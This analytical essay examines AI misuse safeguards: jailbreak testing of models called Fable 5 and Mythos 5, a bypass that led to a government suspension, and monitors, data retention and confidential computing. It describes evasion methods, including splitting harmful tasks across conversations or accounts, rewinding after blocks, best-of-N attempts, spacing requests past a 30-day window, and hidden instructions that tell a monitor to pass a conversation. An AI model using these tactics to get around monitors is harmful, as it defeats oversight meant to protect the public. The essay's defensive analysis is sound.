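Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the public contest is weaker evidence than its size suggests because its contestants attacked a different model. They also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker could do both.

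Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

Within hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still improving the method when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of the safeguards' strength, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Even so, the results suggest that a well-staffed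 state agency could have at least partly bypassed the safeguards within a week.

People outside these programmes also claimed successes, but their claims are hard to judge. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had examined one researcher's examples and concluded that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already publicly available.

### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

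On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government effectively took Fable 5 off the market because of one reported bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to an unnamed source in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week.

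The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had never verified its users' nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

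Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter had not explained the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's findings had convinced officials that people would soon go beyond the flaws in the report and unlock Fable's more dangerous abilities.

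Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given Amazon's researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts made a similar point. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported on an open letter in which 54 security professionals wrote that other models, some of them Chinese, could already identify insecure code. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without good reason.

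Anthropic had the better argument about uplift, but the government's worry was reasonable, because a technique that unlocks something harmless may lead to one that unlocks something worse. The UK testers had gone from single questions to parts of an attack in about two days. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Its categories below universal jailbreaks are narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and minor ones, which unlock only requests that it blocks as a precaution. It classed Amazon's bypass as minor, which describes what the researchers obtained but not how far someone else could have taken the method.

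Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles unreported ones. The fix also caused more false alarms in ordinary debugging, although the bypass had revealed no capability that other available models lacked.

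Even people who favoured export controls on AI criticised how the government had used them. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

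Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would score close to zero on the first criterion. If the company and the government had shared such a scale on June 12, they could have argued about specific criteria, although they might still have disagreed about what the bypass would lead to.

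### Harmful work in harmless pieces

An attacker who can't get past the screen with one request can split the work into pieces that each look innocent. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps. They had an expert break two harmful goals, making a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb, into smaller tasks, and gave the same tasks to nine models in three ways. An attempt counted as a success if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist.

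| How the model received the tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| One at a time in the same conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate conversation | 37.4% |

The rates come from 1,080 runs. As the researchers spread the tasks out, refusals made up a smaller share of the failures, which suggests that the models recognised the overall goal when they could see all of it. But dividing the work made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Both goals are also far easier than building a biological weapon, where an attacker would have to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. A novice may need the assistant's help with that too, and asking for it would reveal the plan.

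A provider can respond by looking at a user's history as well as the current conversation. The simplest way is to check the last few dozen requests, but an attacker can push the revealing ones out of that range by sending harmless ones in between. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a better method, which keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and has a classifier read them together. This improved detection even in histories with many harmless requests.

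Isak and Dressman propose recording what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request looked. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, the system ticks off any component the assistant supplied, and it never removes a tick. Suppose an attack has five components and the system flags anyone who has three. It would flag a user who gets the first component on Monday, asks about recipes all week, gets the second on Saturday, and gets the fourth a month later. Asking about recipes or asking for the first component again doesn't change the count.

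The permanent ticks are also a drawback, because a professional who tests companies' defences could legitimately collect all five components over a year. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can specify every harmful aim in advance, so a system that relies on such a list will miss an attack that its experts didn't think of. But the benchmark also notes that an AI agent working through a divided task often does something harmful in itself, such as collecting passwords, well before the final step. A monitor can catch that without having worked out the whole plan.

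### Many accounts and many companies

A user's history doesn't help if the attacker uses a different account for each part of a task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real campaign against about thirty targets, in which the attackers had Claude do small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic worked out what was happening by combining evidence from separate sessions.

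The researchers built their own version to test how well monitors detect it. They gave the goal to gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, which then assigned narrow, innocent-sounding tasks to copies of a stronger model that weren't given the goal. gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them when it directed the stronger model. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks that divided the work within a single conversation, but only about 20% when the work was spread over separate accounts.

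Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar earlier requests. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set amount, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. In an invented example, five accounts each send a request that scores 0.4. A monitor that flags single requests above 0.8 would ignore all five, but their combined score of 2.0 could be enough to trigger a review by the language model.

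This monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring and hardly delayed 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse the same trick on several accounts. But its advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic, and they added at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A large provider might have a million harmless conversations for each harmful one, with many more innocent requests that happen to resemble each other. The monitor also requires the provider to keep and compare what different people wrote.

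*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor's value depends on how much of the activity it can see, and each company sees only its own traffic. Companies could share warnings about particular accounts or techniques, which would help against attackers who reuse them, but a careful attacker would use a new name at each company.

### Eleven months without the biology screen

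A determined person can also look for access that isn't screened. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

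The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received any warnings. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even someone seeking help with a known type of weapon. It thought such a person could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

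Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed, and Sonnet marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from safety testing. Those 62 are reassuringly few for 133 million exchanges, provided Sonnet didn't miss many. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report.

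Over the same months, Anthropic published research on how hard its classifiers were to fool, but an attacker with a contractor's login wouldn't have needed to fool them.

### Models that need nobody's permission

Critics of screening also point out that a determined person can avoid it by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave out any screener and retrain the model to stop refusing. Screening then protects the public only while the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

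Estimates of the lag depend on what the researchers measure:

- The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from the benchmark scores of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.
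- The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), gave that range for cybersecurity in October.
- On its general index of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may measure the general lag more accurately. None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

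A screen on Fable doesn't stop people from using open models, which can already do some of what worries the people who build screens. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, wrote working exploits for six releases of Firefox, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Supporters of screening reply that even a delay is valuable. If Mythos finds a flaw in an operating system six months before an open model can, the developer has six months to fix it, and the fix is permanent for everyone who installs it. Project Glasswing, the programme that gave Mythos to defenders first, depends on this. Delay is worth less where defences take longer to build. If free access to some ability would lead to one extra attack every two years, a six-month delay prevents a quarter of an attack on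 average. After that, attacks come at the same rate as they would have without the delay, unless somebody has used the time to prepare.

The objection also applies less to casual misusers. The largest open models need much more computing power than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which can run a screener too. A criminal group with money and technical staff can avoid the hosts, so open models weaken screening most against the people it was already least likely to stop.

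### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a developer to decide whether several days of resistance is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable. This one covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

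Red-teamers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each of them takes. When the system would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds a penalty to their time instead, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A second team works out the penalty by measuring how long a banned user needs to get another account.

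The developer then adds this evasion time to the time the project would have taken anyway:

*p*<sub>screened</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unscreened</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of answers the person has obtained, *Q* is the number they would get through each day without a screen, and *E*(*r*) is the time they spend evading the safeguards to get *r* answers. Each *p* is the chance of success after the time in brackets. The equation means that a person with a given set of answers is equally likely to succeed with or without the screen, but takes *E*(*r*) longer to reach that point with it. The screen reduces risk because some people give up during that extra time.

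In an example with invented numbers, a project needs 200 answers and a novice can use five a day, so it takes 40 days with an unscreened assistant. Getting past the screen adds 60 days. The provider also bans the novice four times, and each ban adds five days, which brings the total to 120 days. Anyone who finishes has a 2% chance of causing the harm.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist, per 1,000 who start | Successes per 1,000 who start |
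|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without a screen | 40 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Screen but no bans | 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Screen and bans | 120 | 10 | 0.2 |

The assistant's contribution is the difference from the first row. Without a screen, it adds 1.9 successes per 1,000 attempts, and with the screen and bans it adds 0.1. If 100 people start each year and each success does $10 billion of damage, the screen and bans cut the expected extra damage from $1.9 billion a year to $100 million. The screen alone would leave $300 million. Faster bans would reduce the damage further by making the novice replace accounts more often. The developer releases the assistant only if the risk is below a limit it set beforehand.

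A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy would reduce the evasion time almost to zero. The risk would take time to rise, because a novice who started that day would still need 40 days. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues that used example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit. A developer that kept a promise to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. Anthropic did both within three weeks in June 2026, although it restricted access only because the government required it to.

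A month is too slow for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, including many cyberattacks. Much of the calculation rests on experts' guesses about how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model and warn against relying on a result that shifts a lot when the guesses change slightly. The model also leaves out well-funded groups, so a developer would need a separate argument for them.

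Open-weight models complicate the comparison. Suppose a novice could do the project in 100 days with a model anyone can download. Successes without the company's assistant would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per 1,000, more than the 0.2 with the screened assistant. By this method, the company's product would add no risk, even though the public would be in four times as much danger as before.

The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay on for everyone. The biology classifiers added no evasion time for Anthropic's contractors, and red-teamers who attacked the public version couldn't have discovered that. A developer could test this assumption by regularly sending known harmful requests through every route into the model, including those its staff and contractors use, and checking that the screen blocks them.

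## Whether misuse can be detected without exposing what people write

If a screener checks an exchange and then discards it, no copy remains for an employee, a thief or a court to read. But some attacks take weeks to prepare, and no system can recognise one unless it keeps something from the earlier conversations.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security researcher might routinely ask any of these questions, but together they could mean that someone is preparing a break-in.

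Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login to an AI assistant and uses it to ask about software weaknesses on day 1, remote access on day 10 and detection tools on day 20. Whether anyone notices depends on which records the provider or the bank has kept.

### What a monitor has to remember

Banks and other regulated businesses generally want zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but a screener would probably allow all three of the thief's questions.

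Even for customers with such agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it might see three slightly raised scores on the bank's account. But the bank's own security team could easily produce dozens of similar scores in a week. The monitor that Brown and colleagues designed dealt with this problem by having a language model read the suspicious requests together, which requires someone to have kept the text.

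Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information from earlier activity. His comment appears in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS.

The screening AI could store less than the full text. The checklist that Isak and Dressman proposed would record only that the bank's account had obtained, say, two of the five components of a break-in. This reveals much less than a transcript, so a provider could reasonably keep it for years. However, the monitors Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 read stored conversations.

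### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even for businesses that had zero data retention for its other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of misuse that a single request may not reveal. The attacker makes small changes to the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be impossible to spot from any one request. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

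By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires keeping it or an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

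Under this rule, all three of the thief's sessions are still stored on day 20. The monitor can compare them, a reviewer can read them, and Anthropic can cut off the stolen login. Anthropic also holds a month of the bank's other conversations, nearly all of them unrelated to the thief.

A patient attacker can still exploit the time limit. To avoid ever having two revealing requests in storage at once, someone who needs *n* answers has to wait about

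(*n* − 1) × 30 days

between the first and the last. Three questions would take a little over 60 days. The weapons project in the earlier example, which needed 200 answers, would take more than 16 years. A 30-day window is therefore much better at exposing long projects than short ones, provided the monitor can link the attacker's accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for storing data for a meaningful period, but not for 30 days in particular.

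Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It thought the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Many regulated businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. According to Help Net Security, adding Anthropic to the companies that stored their data meant notifying their own customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. Rules also limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic, however careful, would not be one of those people.

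### Leaving the text with the customer

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing as an alternative for these customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays on computers the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the conversation.

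Anthropic changed course two weeks later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* covers the September 1 announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the text in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 businesses, including a quarter of the Fortune 100.

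The three arrangements compare as follows.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers of their AI platforms | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer |
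| What the monitor reads | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days | Related conversations, over an unstated period | A rolling window of unstated length |
| What a flag produces | Possible access to the conversation for Anthropic's reviewers | A category and severity for OpenAI, and a full alert for the customer | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or answers |
| Who reviews it | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's security team |
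| Exceptions | Longer storage for flagged text and legal duties | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review | Possible longer storage of flagged text, as explained below |

With Private Safety Processing, the bank's three sessions would stay in the bank's storage. On day 20 the monitor would read them together and might send OpenAI an alert that the account showed signs of a serious cyberattack. OpenAI could suspend the account without knowing which software the thief had asked about. The bank would get a more detailed alert, find the sessions in its records and discover the stolen login.

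With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitor would create a Safety Case that the bank's security team could retrieve from its storage. The team would look up the transcripts. It would then report back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). If the thief attacked on day 21, the outcome would depend on how quickly somebody at the bank read the alert.

In its public rules, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when a customer has zero data retention. It does not specify whether this applies to the new arrangement, but Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. A bank would want its contract to settle whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations, because they could be the most sensitive ones.

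### What is in use

Anthropic opened a public beta of its system to eligible customers on November 23, Abdullahi reports. It is available to those who buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and support for Microsoft's is still to come. For Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitor, so the text never leaves that company's systems.

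OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical paper in September. It does not appear to have announced either by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, written at the time of the August preview, cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. Outsiders who have not seen more in private can judge the design only from a short description of its aims.

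Neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks its monitor catches or how many false alarms it raises. Anthropic's conduct suggests it considers the risk from some customers tolerable. While it finished the new system, it gave eligible businesses zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it had called retention essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic presumably had reason to trust these businesses, but anyone who stole one of their logins would have faced a weaker defence for almost three months.

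The new arrangement also limits which services customers can use. Anthropic tells developers that its batch processing service won't accept new jobs and its hosted agent service won't run. Both depend on keeping text on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic says the model's behaviour, price and usage limits don't change.

### Locking the monitor in a sealed computer

Other people may still be able to read a customer's text even if the customer holds the encryption key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes keys that the customer creates in its own cloud and Anthropic uses to encrypt stored data. The customer can check when Anthropic uses the key and withdraw permission to use it. But a monitor can't screen encrypted conversations without first decrypting them, and an administrator of the computer where it runs might then be able to copy the decrypted text.

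Confidential computing is meant to keep what people write private while a program processes it. The processor encrypts the part of its memory that the program uses, with a key that never leaves the chip. The program can read the conversations, but the computer's operating system and administrators can access only encrypted data.

The bank also needs to know which program the sealed computer is running, since it could be one that sends every conversation to an employee. Remote attestation lets the bank check. When the program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The bank's system checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of the approved monitor.

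Apple has used a version of this approach since 2024 to process some AI requests from iPhones. The phones send data only to servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log. Apple's system shows that a company can run the approach at a large scale, though answering a request and then deleting it is simpler than looking for patterns in weeks of requests.

OpenAI has people working on these tools. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues that they can improve safety and privacy together and offer stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. The summary of the talk doesn't mention Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI's August preview doesn't mention sealed hardware, so it would be premature to assume that Private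 Safety Processing uses sealed hardware.

The hardware has weaknesses too. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing under $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge the proof that the right program is running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most attackers but not a dishonest employee of the company that owns it. Customers who want protection from their provider would therefore be better off if another company housed the servers.

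Attestation also can't show that a program works well. It proves that the bank's conversations went to the approved monitor, but that monitor could still wrongly flag every toxicologist. A monitor that relies on a language model is especially hard to check because nobody can predict its verdicts by reading billions of weights. Someone has to test it on examples, as with any other screener. Gogia similarly thinks the architecture is workable and that verification is the hard part.

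### A trusted model as the third party

Two parties who don't trust each other have traditionally had two ways to answer a question about their secrets. They can show the secrets to a person they both trust, or they can use cryptography to calculate the answer without revealing them. Cryptography works well for precise questions, such as which of two sealed bids is higher. But it is far too slow for running a large language model on months of conversations, and nobody can write an exact formula for "preparing a cyberattack".

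*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable AI model could take the place of a trusted person. The parties agree on a model and on the question it will answer. They give it their private information inside an environment that controls where information can go and limits what the model can output. The model returns its answer and keeps none of the information.

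The proposal suits screening because the bank doesn't want the provider to read its conversations, and the provider doesn't want attackers to learn its detection rules. A trusted model could read both and return only "flag" or "no flag".

A model might also help an auditor check the screener by reading a random sample of conversations and reporting only how often the screener was wrong. No extra person would have to read the sample, but the auditor would have to make sure that the model didn't make the same mistakes as the screener.

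A model that keeps no data can't use a conversation from day 1 when it checks one on day 20, so someone else has to store the conversations and supply them again for each check. In Anthropic's new system and one version of OpenAI's, the customer stores and supplies them. The checks therefore need both the private model and the stored text, and thieves can still target the storage.

Shumailov and colleagues show that models can already solve some simple textbook cryptography problems. But cryptography comes with a mathematical proof, given certain assumptions, while this method relies on the model behaving as expected. A conversation might contain hidden instructions telling the monitor to report it as harmless. The limits on the monitor's output would stop it from leaking the full conversation, but they wouldn't make its verdict correct.

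### What a verdict still reveals

Suppose a monitor can report one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity. That makes 32 possible alerts, so each carries at most five bits of information (2<sup>5</sup> = 32). A corrupted monitor would need about 1,000 alerts to smuggle out 625 characters of text, roughly a paragraph. Limiting a monitor to a small set of alerts therefore protects well against bulk copying.

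Limits on how much the screening AI can report offer less protection against a well-chosen question. "Is this company planning to buy its rival?" needs only one bit to answer, and the answer could be worth millions. Even a legitimate alert can reveal private information. If a small vaccine company triggers a high-severity biology flag, its provider learns something about its research. A leaked list of flagged customers could also damage companies that have done nothing wrong.

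Most flagged customers might be innocent. In the earlier example, about six in seven flags were false alarms even after a second check. Monitors that read whole patterns may do better, but OpenAI's staff can't tell a false alarm from a real one if all they see is "biology, high severity". To appeal, the vaccine company can choose to show OpenAI the conversations, but if it keeps them private, it risks losing its account.

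Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, by contrast, a trained reviewer can read a conversation and dismiss a false alarm without involving the customer. For a company with no security staff, that advantage may matter more than control over storage.

### When the customer is the misuser

Sending the alert to the customer works well against a thief with a stolen login, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It should also work when an AI agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into a database. In both cases, the customer's interests match the public's.

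A customer that is itself planning harm, such as a front company, could dismiss a Safety Case as a false alarm and learn from it that its activity had attracted attention. It could then vary its behaviour until the alerts stopped. If the military institute in Anthropic's chikungunya case had been an approved customer under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own staff would have reviewed the warning.

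OpenAI's design handles this better in principle, because the company receives its own signal and can act on it. Anthropic still has the classifiers that check each exchange, and it decides which organisations are eligible. But its published description gives the customer a great deal of control when only the new monitor can detect a pattern. Anthropic could reduce the risk by also receiving each case's category and severity, and by suspending an account if the customer didn't explain a serious case.

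A dishonest customer might also tamper with the stored data. The Stack reports that customers must keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can do so under their own retention policies. Encryption and digital signatures can reveal altered records but can't restore deleted ones. The monitor would have to treat missing records as a warning sign, even though honest customers sometimes lose data.

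### People without a security team

Neither new system covers consumers. Anthropic already kept conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans, so the June rule changed nothing for those users. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is not for people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. A bank can therefore keep its questions about software flaws in its own storage, but when a patient asks about a diagnosis on a consumer plan, the provider stores the text. If the provider's systems flag a consumer's conversation, staff may read it and, in rare cases, contact the police.

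This difference is partly practical, since individuals rarely have their own cloud storage, and alerting a lone user would mean asking the person suspected of misuse to review the evidence. Bargaining power must also matter, because Anthropic designed its system with some of the largest banks in the United States, and no comparable group negotiated for people who pay $20 a month.

A consumer version would need someone other than the user to review flags. The provider could run the monitor in sealed hardware, delete all unflagged conversations, and let an independent reviewer read only the flagged ones. If the monitor flagged 0.05% of conversations, the other 99.95% would stay private. The provider would have to pay for the computing and give up access to text it can use for other purposes, which may explain why businesses got these protections first.

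### When the monitor's rules change

All these protections depend on what the monitor is set to detect, which its operator can change. The closest precedent is the dispute over Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to have iPhones check photos before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phones would have compared the photos' digital fingerprints with those of known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple's staff could have reviewed matches only after an account had about 30.

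In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, the computer security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that scanning on the device would neither reliably prevent crime nor protect people from surveillance. A scanner that looks for abuse images can also look for a banned political cartoon if someone adds the cartoon's fingerprint to the list. The phone's owner can't tell, because fingerprints don't reveal the images they came from. A government that knows the scanner exists can demand additions, and the company can no longer reply that it can't comply. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

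The argument applies more strongly to AI monitors in one respect, because a language model can look for anything its operator can describe in a sentence, whereas Apple's scanner could match only images that resembled those on its list. The operator could change "plans to make a nerve agent" to "plans to organise a strike" in seconds. At launch, Fable 5's screen already covered work on rival AI systems as well as weapons, without any pressure from a government.

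The comparison with Apple's scanner is weaker in another respect. Apple could not see photos on a phone until the owner uploaded them, so the scanner would have given it a way to inspect a place that had been private. An AI provider already has to process a question to answer it, so checking the question then gives the provider little new access. The comparison is closer for the new monitors, which go back to conversations in the customer's own storage after the assistant has answered.

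The phone dispute also showed how attackers can study a scanner they have access to. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders had extracted the matching program from iPhones and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. A company that receives Safety Cases can't extract and examine the monitor like this, but it can try different conversations and see which ones trigger an alert.

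Attestation offers a partial defence against secret changes. If the fingerprint covers the monitor's rules as well as its code, any change to either produces a new fingerprint, and the customer's system can withhold the decryption key until somebody approves the new version. Letting the bank examine the rules itself would give attackers a chance to learn them, but an outside auditor could read them in confidence and confirm that they cover only the agreed dangers.

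This would slow down urgent repairs. Anthropic needed a new classifier within weeks after Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, and a live attack could require one within hours. An auditor could let emergency changes take effect immediately and expire after a few days unless it approved them. The operator could still misuse the monitor during those days, but the record of fingerprints would show that the operator had changed something.
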